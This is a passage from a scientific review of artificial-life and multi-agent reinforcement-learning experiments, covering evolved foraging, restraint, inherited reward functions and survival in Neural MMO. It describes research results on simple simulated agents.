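Experiments outside PolyWorld have had similar results. In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) evolved simple organisms to cross a maze as fast as possible, and found that the minimum complexity of their brains rose with their fitness. A fast organism therefore needed a certain amount of complexity, but more complexity did not necessarily make it faster. If this holds generally, running a simulation for longer will not be enough to produce planners in a world where reflexes are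 sufficient.

### When foraging moves the food

Yaeger's larger simulations took about a week to run 500 generations. Bejjani and colleagues used modern graphics processors to run worlds of more than a million squares for up to 2 million steps in 10 to 14 hours. Their largest runs had an average population of about 63,000 agents.

Their agents have no reward or fitness function, and only mutation changes their controllers. Most have memoryless networks of about 22,000 weights, so each action depends only on what the agent senses at that moment. The agents need water, energy and biomass. Water flows downhill. Biomass, the material of their bodies, stays where it is until an agent picks it up, and energy grows slowly on biomass lying in the open. An agent loses health when it runs short of any of these resources, is attacked or grows old.

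In one series of experiments, the world was a beach with sea on one side. Agents could sense their own state and the resources on their own square, but not the direction they were facing. In a typical run, the agents that started on land soon died of thirst, while those in the sea multiplied. Some of these then strayed ashore, failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. By step 50,000 this had nearly doubled the biomass there. By step 125,000 almost all the biomass was on land, and the sea could no longer support a population. The last agent died at about step 185,000.

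This could happen without any agent overeating. Suppose stray agents carry 2% of the sea's remaining biomass ashore every 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) is left. Each death is a small loss to the population, but together these deaths remove the material from which new agents could form.

The same deaths create a large store of food for any agent that can walk inland, eat and return to the sea. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining. Mining was much easier to evolve when agents had a compass that senses which of four directions they face. An agent turns 90 degrees at a time, so it needs two turns to reverse direction. Without a memory or a compass, it cannot tell whether it has already made the first turn. With a compass, it can follow a rule such as "if water is low, turn until facing the sea, then walk". In a typical run with a compass, some agents began to mine at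 about step 150,000, and they had cleared the beach by step 200,000. The population remained largely stable for the rest of the run.

The table shows how many of the four runs in each set-up developed mining and how many ended in extinction. The researchers counted a run as developing mining if the biomass lying on land fell by at least 10%.

| World size in squares | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
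|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | Fewer than 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Four runs are too few to estimate these chances well, so Bejjani and colleagues added 192 more at two of the world sizes. With the compass taken into account, populations in the 512 × 512 world died out at about one twenty-fifth of the rate in the 128 × 128 world, and mining appeared at about six times the rate. The compass raised the rate at which mining appeared about 35-fold (plausible range 14 to 89).

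To test whether large worlds do better only because they give evolution more chances, as many small worlds would, the researchers compared 4 large worlds, 16 medium ones and 64 small ones. Each set had the same total area and the same total number of founders. When agents had a compass, every population in the large worlds developed mining and none died out. Mining appeared in 15 of the 16 medium worlds but was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out. Larger populations are less likely to die out by chance, and more mutations arise in them before conditions become desperate.

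The shape of the land also affected whether populations developed mining. On an island, any straight walk leads back to water, and all four populations with a compass developed mining, as did three of the four without one. Around a lake, no single direction leads back to water from every shore. Only two of the four lake populations with a compass developed mining, and the other two died out. Two lake populations without a compass also developed mining, but both went extinct more than a million steps later.

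Agents were under survival pressure throughout these runs, including the ones that ended in extinction. Selection could favour agents that returned safely only if mutation produced some in time, and it could not protect the population as a whole.

### Vision and killing

In a second series, the whole world was sea, and agents could attack. An attacker killed every agent in the 3 × 3 block of squares in front of it and could then eat what they had carried. Bejjani and colleagues compared blind agents with agents that saw a 7 × 7 area around themselves. The figures are averages over four runs.

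| World size | Vision | Average population | Share of actions that were attacks | Kills per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | Yes | 63,198 | 1.5% | 0.73 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | No | 22,788 | 6.5% | 0.24 |
| 512 × 512 | Yes | 16,345 | 1.5% | 0.75 |
| 512 × 512 | No | 7,323 | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| 256 × 256 | Yes | 4,213 | 1.4% | 0.76 |
| 256 × 256 | No | 2,473 | 2.1% | 0.69 |

Sighted agents spent less time moving and more time eating, and their worlds supported much larger populations. A view of 3 × 3 squares helped little, and a 9 × 9 view was no better than a 7 × 7 one.

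The evidence on predation is weaker. Bejjani and colleagues interpret the sighted agents' rarer but deadlier attacks as a sign of specialised hunting, but sighted agents also had more neighbours to hit. In the 512 × 512 world there was about one sighted agent for every 16 squares, so an attack on nine random squares would kill 0.56 agents on average. There was about one blind agent for every 36 squares, so the same attack would kill 0.25. Sighted agents exceeded their figure by about a third and blind agents by about a half. Blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where even an unaimed attack could kill several others, and in the 128 × 128 world they killed more per attack than sighted agents did. The number of kills per attack is therefore not enough to establish that sighted agents aimed.

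A change to the rules gives better evidence that selection affected how often agents attacked. When the researchers halved attack damage, agents evolved to attack less often and spend more time foraging, and populations grew. Killing spread to the extent that it benefited the killers. Unlike Sugarscape's agents, these agents could have evolved to be peaceful.

### Restraint in a world that never resets

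Many evolution experiments reset the world after each generation, which wipes out any damage the agents have done. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) let a population of up to 1,000 agents live in the same world for a million steps. Their agents have networks of 2,445 weights, smaller than Bejjani's, but do have a memory.

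An agent starts with 3 units of energy, which is also the most it can store. It loses 0.025 per step and gains 1 from each item of food, so it has to eat once every 40 steps to break even. It dies after 200 steps without energy, or at age 650 steps. An agent that keeps its energy above a threshold for 140 steps produces one offspring on its own square. Eating more than this requires does not speed up reproduction, so there is less reason for greed than in a world where parents must gather a surplus.

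Overeating also harms an agent, because new food spreads from existing food. In the most fertile part of the world, an empty square beside food has about a 0.2% chance per step of growing some, roughly 40 times the chance of a square with no food nearby. An agent that clears a patch therefore destroys most of its future food supply.

Three of the five populations collapsed, even though the researchers had tuned the settings to find a stable world. In the run they studied most closely, food was plentiful at first, and agents that moved fast and ate freely did well. The population grew and stripped most of the map. After about 200,000 steps, a second type of agent became common. These agents stayed near a patch, left much of it uneaten and waited for it to spread. The two types then coexisted. In the other surviving run, the agents destroyed nearly all the large patches, and fast travellers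 remained the majority. Both runs had the same rules, so chance events early in a run can determine whether any large patches are left for restrained agents to preserve.

Besides watching the main run, Hamon and colleagues took 50 evolved agents from it and tested each alone in small worlds with different amounts of food. Nine of them took a smaller share of their chances to eat when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. Random variation could explain one or two of the nine, but probably not all of them. The other 41 showed no clear difference.

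In a further test, Hamon and colleagues let the agents reproduce. As newcomers appeared, agents ate more on average, then slowed down again and spread out, so their restraint depended on the presence of other agents as well as on food. Since offspring are born beside their parents, leaving food uneaten could also benefit relatives, as Hamilton's rule requires, but the researchers left this to future experiments.

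This restraint, like the seasonal migrations in Sugarscape, need not involve foresight, because a network that eats less when more food is in view would behave in much the same way.

### From behaviour to controller

The controllers in all these worlds are tiny by current standards, which limits what their behaviour can reveal about more capable systems but should also make the controllers easier to analyse. A network without memory cannot form a plan and remember it, but it can follow a sequence of steps if its sensory inputs indicate which step comes next. Bejjani's miners could complete a long round trip this way, guided only by their water stores and a compass.

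Removing one feature at a time has revealed more than observation alone. Removing food from carcasses changed the explanation of PolyWorld's cannibals, and removing the compass showed what mining depends on. None of these three projects exposed its evolved agents to an unfamiliar kind of danger, so they did not test whether self-preserving behaviour transfers.

Bejjani and colleagues tested how sensitive mining is to the design of the world and its agents. In the 256 × 256 world, mutations ten times smaller or ten times larger than usual led to extinction. Populations with the smallest networks, a single layer of 32 units, also died out, as did half of those with the largest networks. In the 512 × 512 world, agents with either size of network mined reliably. Starting with 128 agents instead of 8,192 made little difference, because populations soon grew or shrank to what the food could support.

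*Genesis* (2026) continues in this direction with a platform for studying which parts of a simulated world keep evolution going after the experimenter removes the fitness function. It describes the question as empirically unexamined, which overlooks much of what Bejjani and Hamon had done. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026), a related paper, reports three experiments on agents that evolve without a score. According to *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), much of the research on evolving neural networks still judges agents against explicit objectives and gives less attention to lasting worlds where success depends on finding energy, reproducing and surviving among other changing populations.

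## Experiments in which evolution sets the agent's own rewards

In some artificial worlds, agents inherit what they find rewarding and learn during their lives how to get it. Selection can then shape something more like a motive than a fixed response to food or attackers. It might favour agents that value staying alive, or ones that value things that usually accompany it, such as the sight of food.

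### One network to judge and one to act

David Ackley and Michael Littman introduced this approach in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into one number for how good its situation is, and its weights never change during the agent's life. The action network chooses moves, and the agent adjusts it by learning:

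1. The agent evaluates its situation, for example at 0.4, and makes a move.
2. It evaluates the new situation.
3. If the number has risen, say to 0.6, the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar situations. If the number has fallen, it becomes less likely to.

The agent therefore learns to seek whatever its evaluation network scores highly, whether or not that benefits the agent. An agent born with a network that scores carnivores highly would learn to approach them. Only selection can correct such a score, because agents that act on it tend to die.

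Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution outlasted the others, and that populations with only learning outlasted those with only evolution. They published few of their settings and no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt their simulated world and ran each set-up 4,000 times. A run ended when every agent had died, or after 2,000 steps.

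| How the agents' networks could change | Average population lifetime in steps | Runs that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Neither | 905 | 133 |
| No network, random moves | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Both of the original findings held, but evolution alone did worse than moving at random. The runs were probably too short for selection to achieve much. An agent with a full store of energy can make about 333 moves without eating, and the average population lasted only two or three times that long.

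Learning alone helped even though these agents inherited nothing, so its benefit cannot have come from evaluations that selection had improved. Evolution added another 61 steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo made a bigger difference by replacing the networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. With these rules, agents that only learned lasted 1,149 steps on average, longer than network agents that both learned and evolved. Population lifetimes are therefore a poor measure of whether selection has produced good values.

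### Harmful values that good habits hide

In Ackley and Littman's longest runs, of more than 3 million steps, agents at first had to learn that plants were worth approaching. Over many generations, selection built this tendency into the inherited action network, so that newborns approached plants without having to learn. Biologists call this gradual replacement of learned behaviour by innate behaviour the Baldwin effect.

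Inherited evaluations matter less once agents behave well from birth. Ackley and Littman observed what they called shielding, in which a well-adapted action network protects a badly adapted evaluation network from selection. Harmful values could persist because the agents still behaved well.

Suppose, for example, that an agent inherits a strong tendency to flee carnivores, but a mutation makes its evaluation network score carnivores highly. Each time the agent flees, its evaluation falls, so it becomes slightly less likely to flee again. Given enough time, it would unlearn the habit. But if only one such agent in 100 lives long enough to unlearn it, and those agents lose a fifth of their offspring as a result, the mutation reduces its carriers' offspring by an average of 0.2%. In a population of 100, luck in who reproduces usually outweighs an effect that small, so the mutation can spread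 almost as easily as a harmless one.

The same mutation could become dangerous if agents began to live longer or met carnivores more often, because many more of them would then unlearn fleeing and start to approach the carnivores. An observer who had watched only their behaviour would have had no warning of this change.

The evidence for shielding in this world still comes from the original runs. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo stopped their runs at 2,000 steps and suggest longer ones to see whether the effect also appears with rule-based controllers.

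### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

Shielding hides values from selection, but it does not explain which values selection would favour if it could act on them freely. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat this as a search problem. They take a learning agent, give it a candidate reward, let it live out its life in many sampled environments and average its fitness. The optimal reward r* is the candidate with the highest average:

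r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)].

Here h is the history of one lifetime spent learning from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The agent tries to maximise r and has no direct access to F.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, apply this definition to a 6 × 6 grid world with boxes of food in two randomly chosen corners. Fitness is the number of meals an agent eats in 10,000 steps. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat then or the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. The researchers tested 54,000 rewards. The table compares the best of them with the best reward that depended only on eating.

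| Situation | Best reward | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just eaten, one box open, the other closed | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.005 |

Under the best reward, opening a box and eating from it is worth 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 if the other box is open, but 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 if the other box is closed. Both meals add equally to fitness, but the difference in reward encourages the agent to run back and forth between the boxes. The trip usually takes less time than the ten steps an open box takes, on average, to close. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box.

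In a second version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best reward still penalized hungry agents less when they opened a box (−0.01) than when they did not (−0.05). Agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. The same reward would have kept them opening empty boxes if food had never appeared.

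Rewarding agents for activities other than eating helps them because their lives are short. Singh and colleagues point out that in a stable world, a learner with enough time and a learning method guaranteed to find the best behaviour would reach maximum fitness even if it were rewarded only for eating.

The learner's limitations matter too. In another world, a bird-like agent searches the ends of three corridors for a worm, which it can see only when it reaches the worm's square. After each meal, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent's planning model ignores where the agent has recently been, so the agent keeps expecting worms where it found them before.

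| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly novelty, with a little for eating | 408.7 |

The best reward function weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989. Novelty was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action in the same state after 20 steps therefore earned 0.989 × 0.95 = 0.94, more than six times the reward for eating. The agent rewarded only for eating got stuck and so ate almost nothing.

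Singh and colleagues' thirst experiment modeled something closer to a survival need. Fitness again depended only on eating, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based only on eating included a penalty for thirst, even though drinking itself added nothing to fitness. The penalty had to be about the right size, because some reward functions made agents drink so much that they had too little time to eat.

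Rewarding agents for having energy, as a proxy for survival, can work against reproduction. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) let agents decide when to mate and rewarded them according to their energy. The agents learned to avoid mating until the researchers added a separate reward for it.

In their two-box and worm experiments, Singh and colleagues searched directly for good rewards instead of simulating agents that breed and die. Their results indicate which rewards selection should favour, but not whether selection through births and deaths would find them.

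### Rewards that evolved through birth and death

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated agents that inherit one reward for eating and another for movement. The founders' reward values were near-random, and mutations were added at each birth. Each agent learned from its own rewards throughout its life. A positive reward for food evolved reliably. Some agents evolved a slightly negative reward for movement, as one would expect when movement uses energy, while others evolved a strongly positive one and may have wasted energy as a result.

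Selection shaped less important rewards poorly. When the researchers added food with a fifth of the usual energy, or poisonous food that took away 0.4 units, the rewards for these items were unstable, while the reward for normal food remained stable. With too much food, rewards stopped evolving.

Kanagawa and Doya later added predators and let prey inherit rewards for seeing predators and other prey. Inborn habits could protect a bad value from selection in Ackley and Littman's world, but not in this one, because newborns start with random networks and inherit none of their parents' learned behaviour.

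In three of the five main runs, most prey evolved to find the sight of a predator unpleasant, which Kanagawa and Doya interpret as fear. In the other two, most prey found it rewarding. Those prey also found the sight of other prey strongly rewarding, so grouping together may have replaced individual escape as a defence. In one run where fear was more common, two lineages coexisted for millions of steps. One stayed in larger groups, while the other turned away from predators more sharply and eventually became more numerous.

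Predators with large mouths often evolved a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this may have prevented overhunting. In one run with large mouths, the predators had strong rewards for eating and for seeing prey, and they died out after the prey population suddenly fell.

The clearest example of a misleading value comes from a version with pitfalls instead of predators. An agent that fell into a pit lost 10 units of energy, as much as ten items of food provided. Yet in all five populations that survived, agents evolved to find the sight of a pit rewarding. Kanagawa and Doya suspect this happened because food accumulated around the pits, so agents that approached them could gather enough to reproduce. Many agents also died there, though a few survived three or four falls.

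If food were spread evenly, this liking would lead agents into danger for no benefit. Kanagawa and Doya did not test this, but it follows from how their agents learn, because the reward depends on seeing a pit and would remain after the food had gone.

None of these evolved rewards refers to survival itself, partly because the researchers let evolution set rewards only for eating, movement and what an agent saw. The experiments therefore show that selection can make agents value cues, but they cannot show that selection would favor this over making agents value staying alive directly.

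Weak learners would probably do better with rewards for cues than with rewards for reproduction itself. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, notes that a reward for each surviving offspring would come so rarely that an agent would struggle to learn the many steps leading to it. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, quoted by Singh and colleagues, make a related argument about human preferences. An agent that fully understood the world would do best by valuing only its expected number of descendants, while one with less understanding benefits from also valuing things like food and sex. On this view, the advantage of rewarding cues should shrink as learners become more capable. Even then, agents would value descendants directly and survival only as a means to having them.

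### When a rewarded cue turns harmful

Bailey tested what happens when a reward is no longer useful. In the simulated world, agents earn rewards for eating and reproducing, plus a reward of 0.3 for each coin they pick up. The coins have no use, and collecting them takes time and energy. A few coins do no harm, but when Bailey supplied at least 50 every ten seconds, agents that could not learn or change their rewards spent so much time collecting that every population died out.

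Bailey then gradually raised the supply, starting at 10 coins every ten seconds, and varied what could change in response. The table shows how many populations survived.

| What could change | Faster rise in coins | Slower rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Inherited bodily traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and bodily traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
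| Learned behaviour and rewards | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| All three | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Learning delayed the collapse but could not prevent it while the reward for coins stayed fixed. The agents also received a penalty of 1 for dying before their maximum age. Collecting fewer coins would have earned them more reward overall, because they would have lived longer, eaten more and had more offspring, but they did not learn this in time. A penalty for death can therefore fail to produce self-preserving behaviour in agents when a more frequent reward encourages behaviour that shortens their lives.

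In the populations that could change their rewards, offspring inherited a higher reward for coins if their mother had earned more from coins than expected for her age, and a lower reward if she had earned less. Mothers that ignored coins tended to have more offspring, so the average reward for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.04. Unlike in ordinary genetic inheritance, a mother's experience changed what she passed on, which probably works faster than random mutation.

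When picking up a coin also used a little energy and made reproduction less likely, 9 of 12 populations survived. When the coins were strongly poisonous, all 12 died out before their rewards had changed enough. When coins instead provided energy, the reward for them rose to its maximum and the reward for eating ordinary food fell well below its original level. If those coins had later disappeared, the agents would have inherited only a weak reward for eating the food they then needed.

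A harmful value can persist when good habits hide it from selection, or it can destroy a population before inheritance can change the value. In Bailey's populations with fixed rewards, a liking for coins persisted even though it made the agents less likely to survive.

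## Neural MMO and reinforcement learning for survival

In most reinforcement learning, a designer sets the agent's rewards, and in some worlds the designer rewards agents simply for staying alive. The best-known example is Neural MMO, a research platform modelled on massively multiplayer online games, where many players share a persistent world. Joseph Suarez began it as an intern at OpenAI and introduced it with Du and colleagues in *Neural MMO* (2019).

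This reward directly favours agents that survive, as a written score that counts time alive does. The agents' unrewarded behaviours, such as dividing up territory and avoiding or attacking other agents, are therefore more informative.

### One time step

The world is a map of square tiles, and time advances in steps called ticks. In the 2019 version, each tick goes as follows:

1. If there is room for another agent, the program adds one at the edge of the map.
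2. Each agent's neural network receives the 15 × 15 tiles around it, including the health, food, water and position of any agents there.
3. The network chooses one move and one attack.
4. The program carries out these actions and updates each agent's food, water and health. Agents still alive receive a reward of 1.
5. The program removes the dead, and some of the food grows back.

Agents start with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 of health, and use 1 unit of food and 1 of water per tick. When either runs out, the agent loses 1 health per tick, or 2 if both have run out. An agent that finds neither therefore dies after about 37 ticks.

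Water never runs out, but food has to regrow. Entering a forest tile provides 5 units of food and strips the tile, which then has a 2.5% chance of regrowing at each tick and so takes 40 ticks on average to recover. An agent needs one forest tile every 5 ticks, so each agent that lives by foraging needs at least 8 forest tiles, and 128 agents need more than 1,000.

Agents can also take food and water by attacking others, gaining one unit of each per point of damage. A close-range attack does 10 points of damage, enough to kill a healthy agent. Attacks from further away do 1 or 2 points, and the longest-range one also freezes the target for two ticks. Agents can stand still, but their list of attacks has no option for not attacking. Some of the fighting therefore comes from the design, and whether agents approach or avoid others is better evidence of what they learned.

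### One training update

Agents in the same population share one network. The program records their experience in 100 copies of the world and then updates the network:

1. For each action, it adds up the rewards the agent received from then until its death, with later rewards counting for less (γ = 0.99).
2. It subtracts the total that the network had predicted at that moment.
3. It makes the action more likely in similar situations if the difference is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

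Suppose the network predicts that an agent will live another 50 ticks, but the agent steps away from a rival and lives another 100. The discounted rewards total about 63, compared with a prediction of about 39, so the network becomes more likely to choose stepping away next time.

When an agent dies, its network stays in use, so newcomers benefit from the dead agent's experience.

### The reward in each version

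| Version | Reward or score |
|---|---|
| 2019 | +1 for each tick alive |
| 2021 | −1 for dying, 0 otherwise |
| First 2022 contest | Points for exploring, foraging, acquiring equipment and killing |
| Second 2022 contest | Points for outlasting other teams, plus 0.5 per kill |
| 2023 contest | Share of assigned tasks completed |

The first two rewards favour the same strategies. An agent that lives for T ticks receives a total of (1 − γᵀ) ÷ (1 − γ) under the first and −γᵀ under the second, so the first total equals (1 + the second) ÷ (1 − γ). Contest entrants could train their agents with their own rewards, and the table lists only how the organisers scored the agents.

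### Crowding, territory and avoidance

To test the effects of competition, Suarez and colleagues trained agents in worlds of one, two, four or eight populations, with room for 16 agents per population. They then merged pairs of these worlds and compared how long the agents lived. Agents from the more crowded training world always lived longer.

This tournament cannot separate the effect of more agents from that of more populations, so the researchers varied each separately on a single fixed map. With more agents, the population covered more of the map. Exploring earned no reward, but agents had to go further to find food that others had not taken.

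Adding populations led them to forage in different areas. A single population tended to follow one long path into the map, while eight took many shorter ones. Suarez and colleagues explain that agents cannot outcompete others with the same network, so each population looks for an area that can feed all its members. This division of territory was less clear when agents also had reasons to fight, and it does not show that populations defended borders.

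When the map varied, populations of 8, 32 and 128 all explored well, so exploration alone probably does not explain the tournament results. Suarez and colleagues suggest that small populations learn strategies that fail under stronger competition.

A later experiment in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of crowding in a world without fighting.

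| Maximum population in training | Average lifetime in ticks | Average distance from starting point in tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 7.7 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 |
| 256 | 227 | 15.4 |

Agents from small populations had learned to forage only near their starting points, and starved when the researchers tested them in more crowded worlds.

The 2019 agents also learned to avoid one another. The network's prediction of future reward is in effect an estimate of how long the agent will live. The researchers placed an imaginary second agent on each nearby tile and recorded how this estimate changed. After a few minutes of training, the results formed what OpenAI calls a "bull's eye" avoidance pattern, which it links to more effective foraging. In worlds with fighting, the estimates later reflected the ranges of different attacks. As with the apparent fleeing in PolyWorld, such behavior does not require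 a concept of danger.

### Learning to fight shortens lives

In the 2021 version, agents rewarded only for avoiding death first learned to forage and explore, then to fight one another. Finally, they learned to pick out computer-controlled characters that do not fight back, which gave them combat experience and armour.

Average lifetimes fell as fighting spread. The table shows lifetimes in ticks for agents living among copies of themselves on the smaller of two standard maps.

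| Controller | Forages only | Forages and fights |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 132 | 52 |
| Hand-written | 252 | 77 |

Fighting could still benefit each agent. When fighting was allowed in the 2019 tournaments, populations trained to fight easily beat those trained only to forage. As the populations learned to survive, they collectively made the world more dangerous for all agents.

Teamwork was harder to learn. When Suarez and colleagues put agents in teams of four with shared rewards, they had to prevent attacks on teammates and add a reward for attacking others before the agents learned anything significant. The agents then split into pairs to fight other pairs.

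### A contest to survive the longest

Neural MMO later became the basis for public contests. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which the stated goal was to survive as long as possible, but the scoring also rewarded kills. Sixteen teams of eight agents shared each world. The last surviving team received 10 points, the next seven received 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the rest received none. Each kill added 0.5 points, so a team that came second with nine kills (10.5 points) would outscore the last surviving team if that team had no kills.

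A team counted as alive until its last member died. Seven of the eight members could die early without directly lowering the team's score, because the number of survivors mattered only in a tie. The score therefore rewarded the team's survival more than that of its members, although a larger team would usually be better at fighting and foraging.

From tick 240, a damaging fog closed in and forced the remaining teams together. Most entrants played cautiously, hoping for the 10 survival points. The winning entry, realikun, fought more from the start, so its agents were stronger when fighting became unavoidable. Another aggressive entry, passerby, took more damage and survived less often than doublez, which avoided unnecessary fights. Aggression therefore did not reliably improve survival, even under rules that rewarded it.

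The organisers trained their own opponent teams, whose behaviour depended heavily on the reward. General rewards for skills such as attacking and gathering produced a "reckless" team. Further training with an extra reward produced a "ruthless" team that cooperated better, while added penalties produced a "coward" team that never attacked stronger rivals first.

The contest also had a market where agents could trade, and eight skills that allowed team members to take up different professions. Agents tended to keep weapons and healing potions and sell other items when their bags were full. They generally asked more for better weapons, but sometimes cut the price of top-level tools that might not sell. The contest score did not reward trade, though entrants may have rewarded it in training.

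Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural MMO 2.0* that agents within a team differed little in their roles and that even the best entries did not learn to use all of the game's systems. They think the survival objective was too broad and so favoured a few dominant strategies.

### From survival to assigned tasks

Version 2.0 lets researchers give each agent or team its own task, such as reaching a place, acquiring an item or defeating other agents. Researchers can therefore study whether agents preserve themselves when survival is mainly a means to completing a task.

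In *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025) ranked 86 submissions by how long their agents lived and by how many tasks they completed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.91. This may be because staying alive helps with most tasks, or because generally skilled agents do well at both.

One entry's designer meant to penalise death but made a coding error that gave agents a reward of 0.02 for dying. The entry still came fourth and completed 10.6% of its tasks, compared with 6.4% for the organisers' baseline. Completing a task earned a reward of 3, which is 150 times as much, so an agent with a realistic chance of finishing its task would lose far more than it gained by dying. There was no comparison run without the error, so its effect on the agents' behaviour is unknown.

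Neural MMO's later successors have moved further from the survival question. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (2024) added smaller games and trained a single network to play several of them. Suarez (2025) lists Neural MMO 3 among the simulators that work with his training software, *PufferLib 2.0*. Puffer, the company behind the software, uses Neural MMO as one of its harder tests, with networks of 2 to 3 million weights.

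### Unseen maps, opponents and tasks

The 2021 agents coped well with new maps if they had trained on enough different ones.

| Maps used in training | Lifetime on training maps | Lifetime on unseen maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 53 |
| 32 | 62 | 62 |
| 256 | 63 | 62 |
| 16,384 | 52 | 53 |

Agents trained on one map had lifetimes about a fifth shorter when they moved to new maps, but those trained on 32 maps showed no such drop. Lifetimes were shorter with 16,384 training maps, though this result is hard to interpret because training times differed and agents were also learning to fight one another.

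Changing the size of the map had a less predictable effect. On large maps, agents trained on small maps lived for 73 ticks, longer than the 57 ticks of agents trained on large maps, possibly because training on large maps was less stable. On small maps, agents trained on large maps lived for only 35 ticks, compared with 52 for those trained on small maps. A hand-written combat agent lasted 426 ticks on the large maps, so none of the learned agents had come close to mastering them.

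New opponents were a harder test. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* that some entries in the first 2022 contest did well against the organisers' fixed opponents but fell behind against other entrants. The winning entry explored much less when its opponents were strong. In the second contest, 22 entries won all ten of their games against hand-written opponents, but only 3 did so against opponents trained by reinforcement learning.

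The 2023 contest combined new maps and opponents with new tasks. Only about 2% of the test tasks exactly matched a training task. The best entry completed 25.2% of its tasks in the final, but 17.1% in an earlier round where copies of itself controlled all the other agents. Choe and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the opponents.

These tests show that learned survival skills can transfer to new places and rivals. All of them kept the same basic needs and dangers, so they don't show whether agents would protect themselves from an unfamiliar kind of threat.

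### When success changes the size of a population

Neural MMO's designers set the number of agents. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) divided agents among separate copies of a world, called islands, and made the number on each island depend instead on the agents' success. Agents of the same species shared a network, and if they earned more reward on one island than on others, the program tended to send more of them there in the next round. The total size of each species stayed fixed, so this was closer to migration than to birth and death.

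The first experiment used a game about clams. A young clam can swim, but once it settles it stays put and earns a reward by filtering food from the water. Settling immediately gives a steady reward, but the best food patches are more than 10 steps away. Agents that trained alone always settled immediately, since a slightly longer swim only delayed their reward. Adding a reward for curiosity only occasionally led them to the patches.

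On a crowded island, clams whose shells touched earned no reward, so they learned to swim further before settling and eventually found the patches. They still swam there when the researchers tested them alone, though this was also the most rewarding choice for a lone clam.

A comparison with a fixed population of 32 agents suggests that most of the benefit came from crowding itself. These agents also found the patches, but less consistently, and later went back to settling immediately.

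In a second game, agents ate two types of shrub and earned more by eating the same type repeatedly. Each type grew better when fewer shrubs of the other type were nearby, so specialists in one type helped specialists in the other. Agents earned more on average in worlds with four species than in worlds with one, because each species could learn a single role. As in Neural MMO, separately trained networks made it easier for agents to divide up a world.

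### Scarcity and aggression

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) isolated the effect of scarcity on fighting, which none of the Neural MMO experiments did. It used a simpler game in which two agents collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. Either agent can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the victim for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no reward and no agent dies permanently, so the only reason to attack is to collect apples without competition.

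The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed an agent from the game, and trained the agents for 40 million steps under each combination. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or hits removed rivals for longer.

Suppose one apple grows every two steps and each agent can collect at most one per step. Two agents sharing equally get 0.25 apples each per step, while one alone gets 0.5. Removing a rival for 20 steps therefore gains 5 apples, which is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 20 steps to aim and fire. If two apples grow at every step, both agents can already collect one per step, so removing the rival gains nothing.

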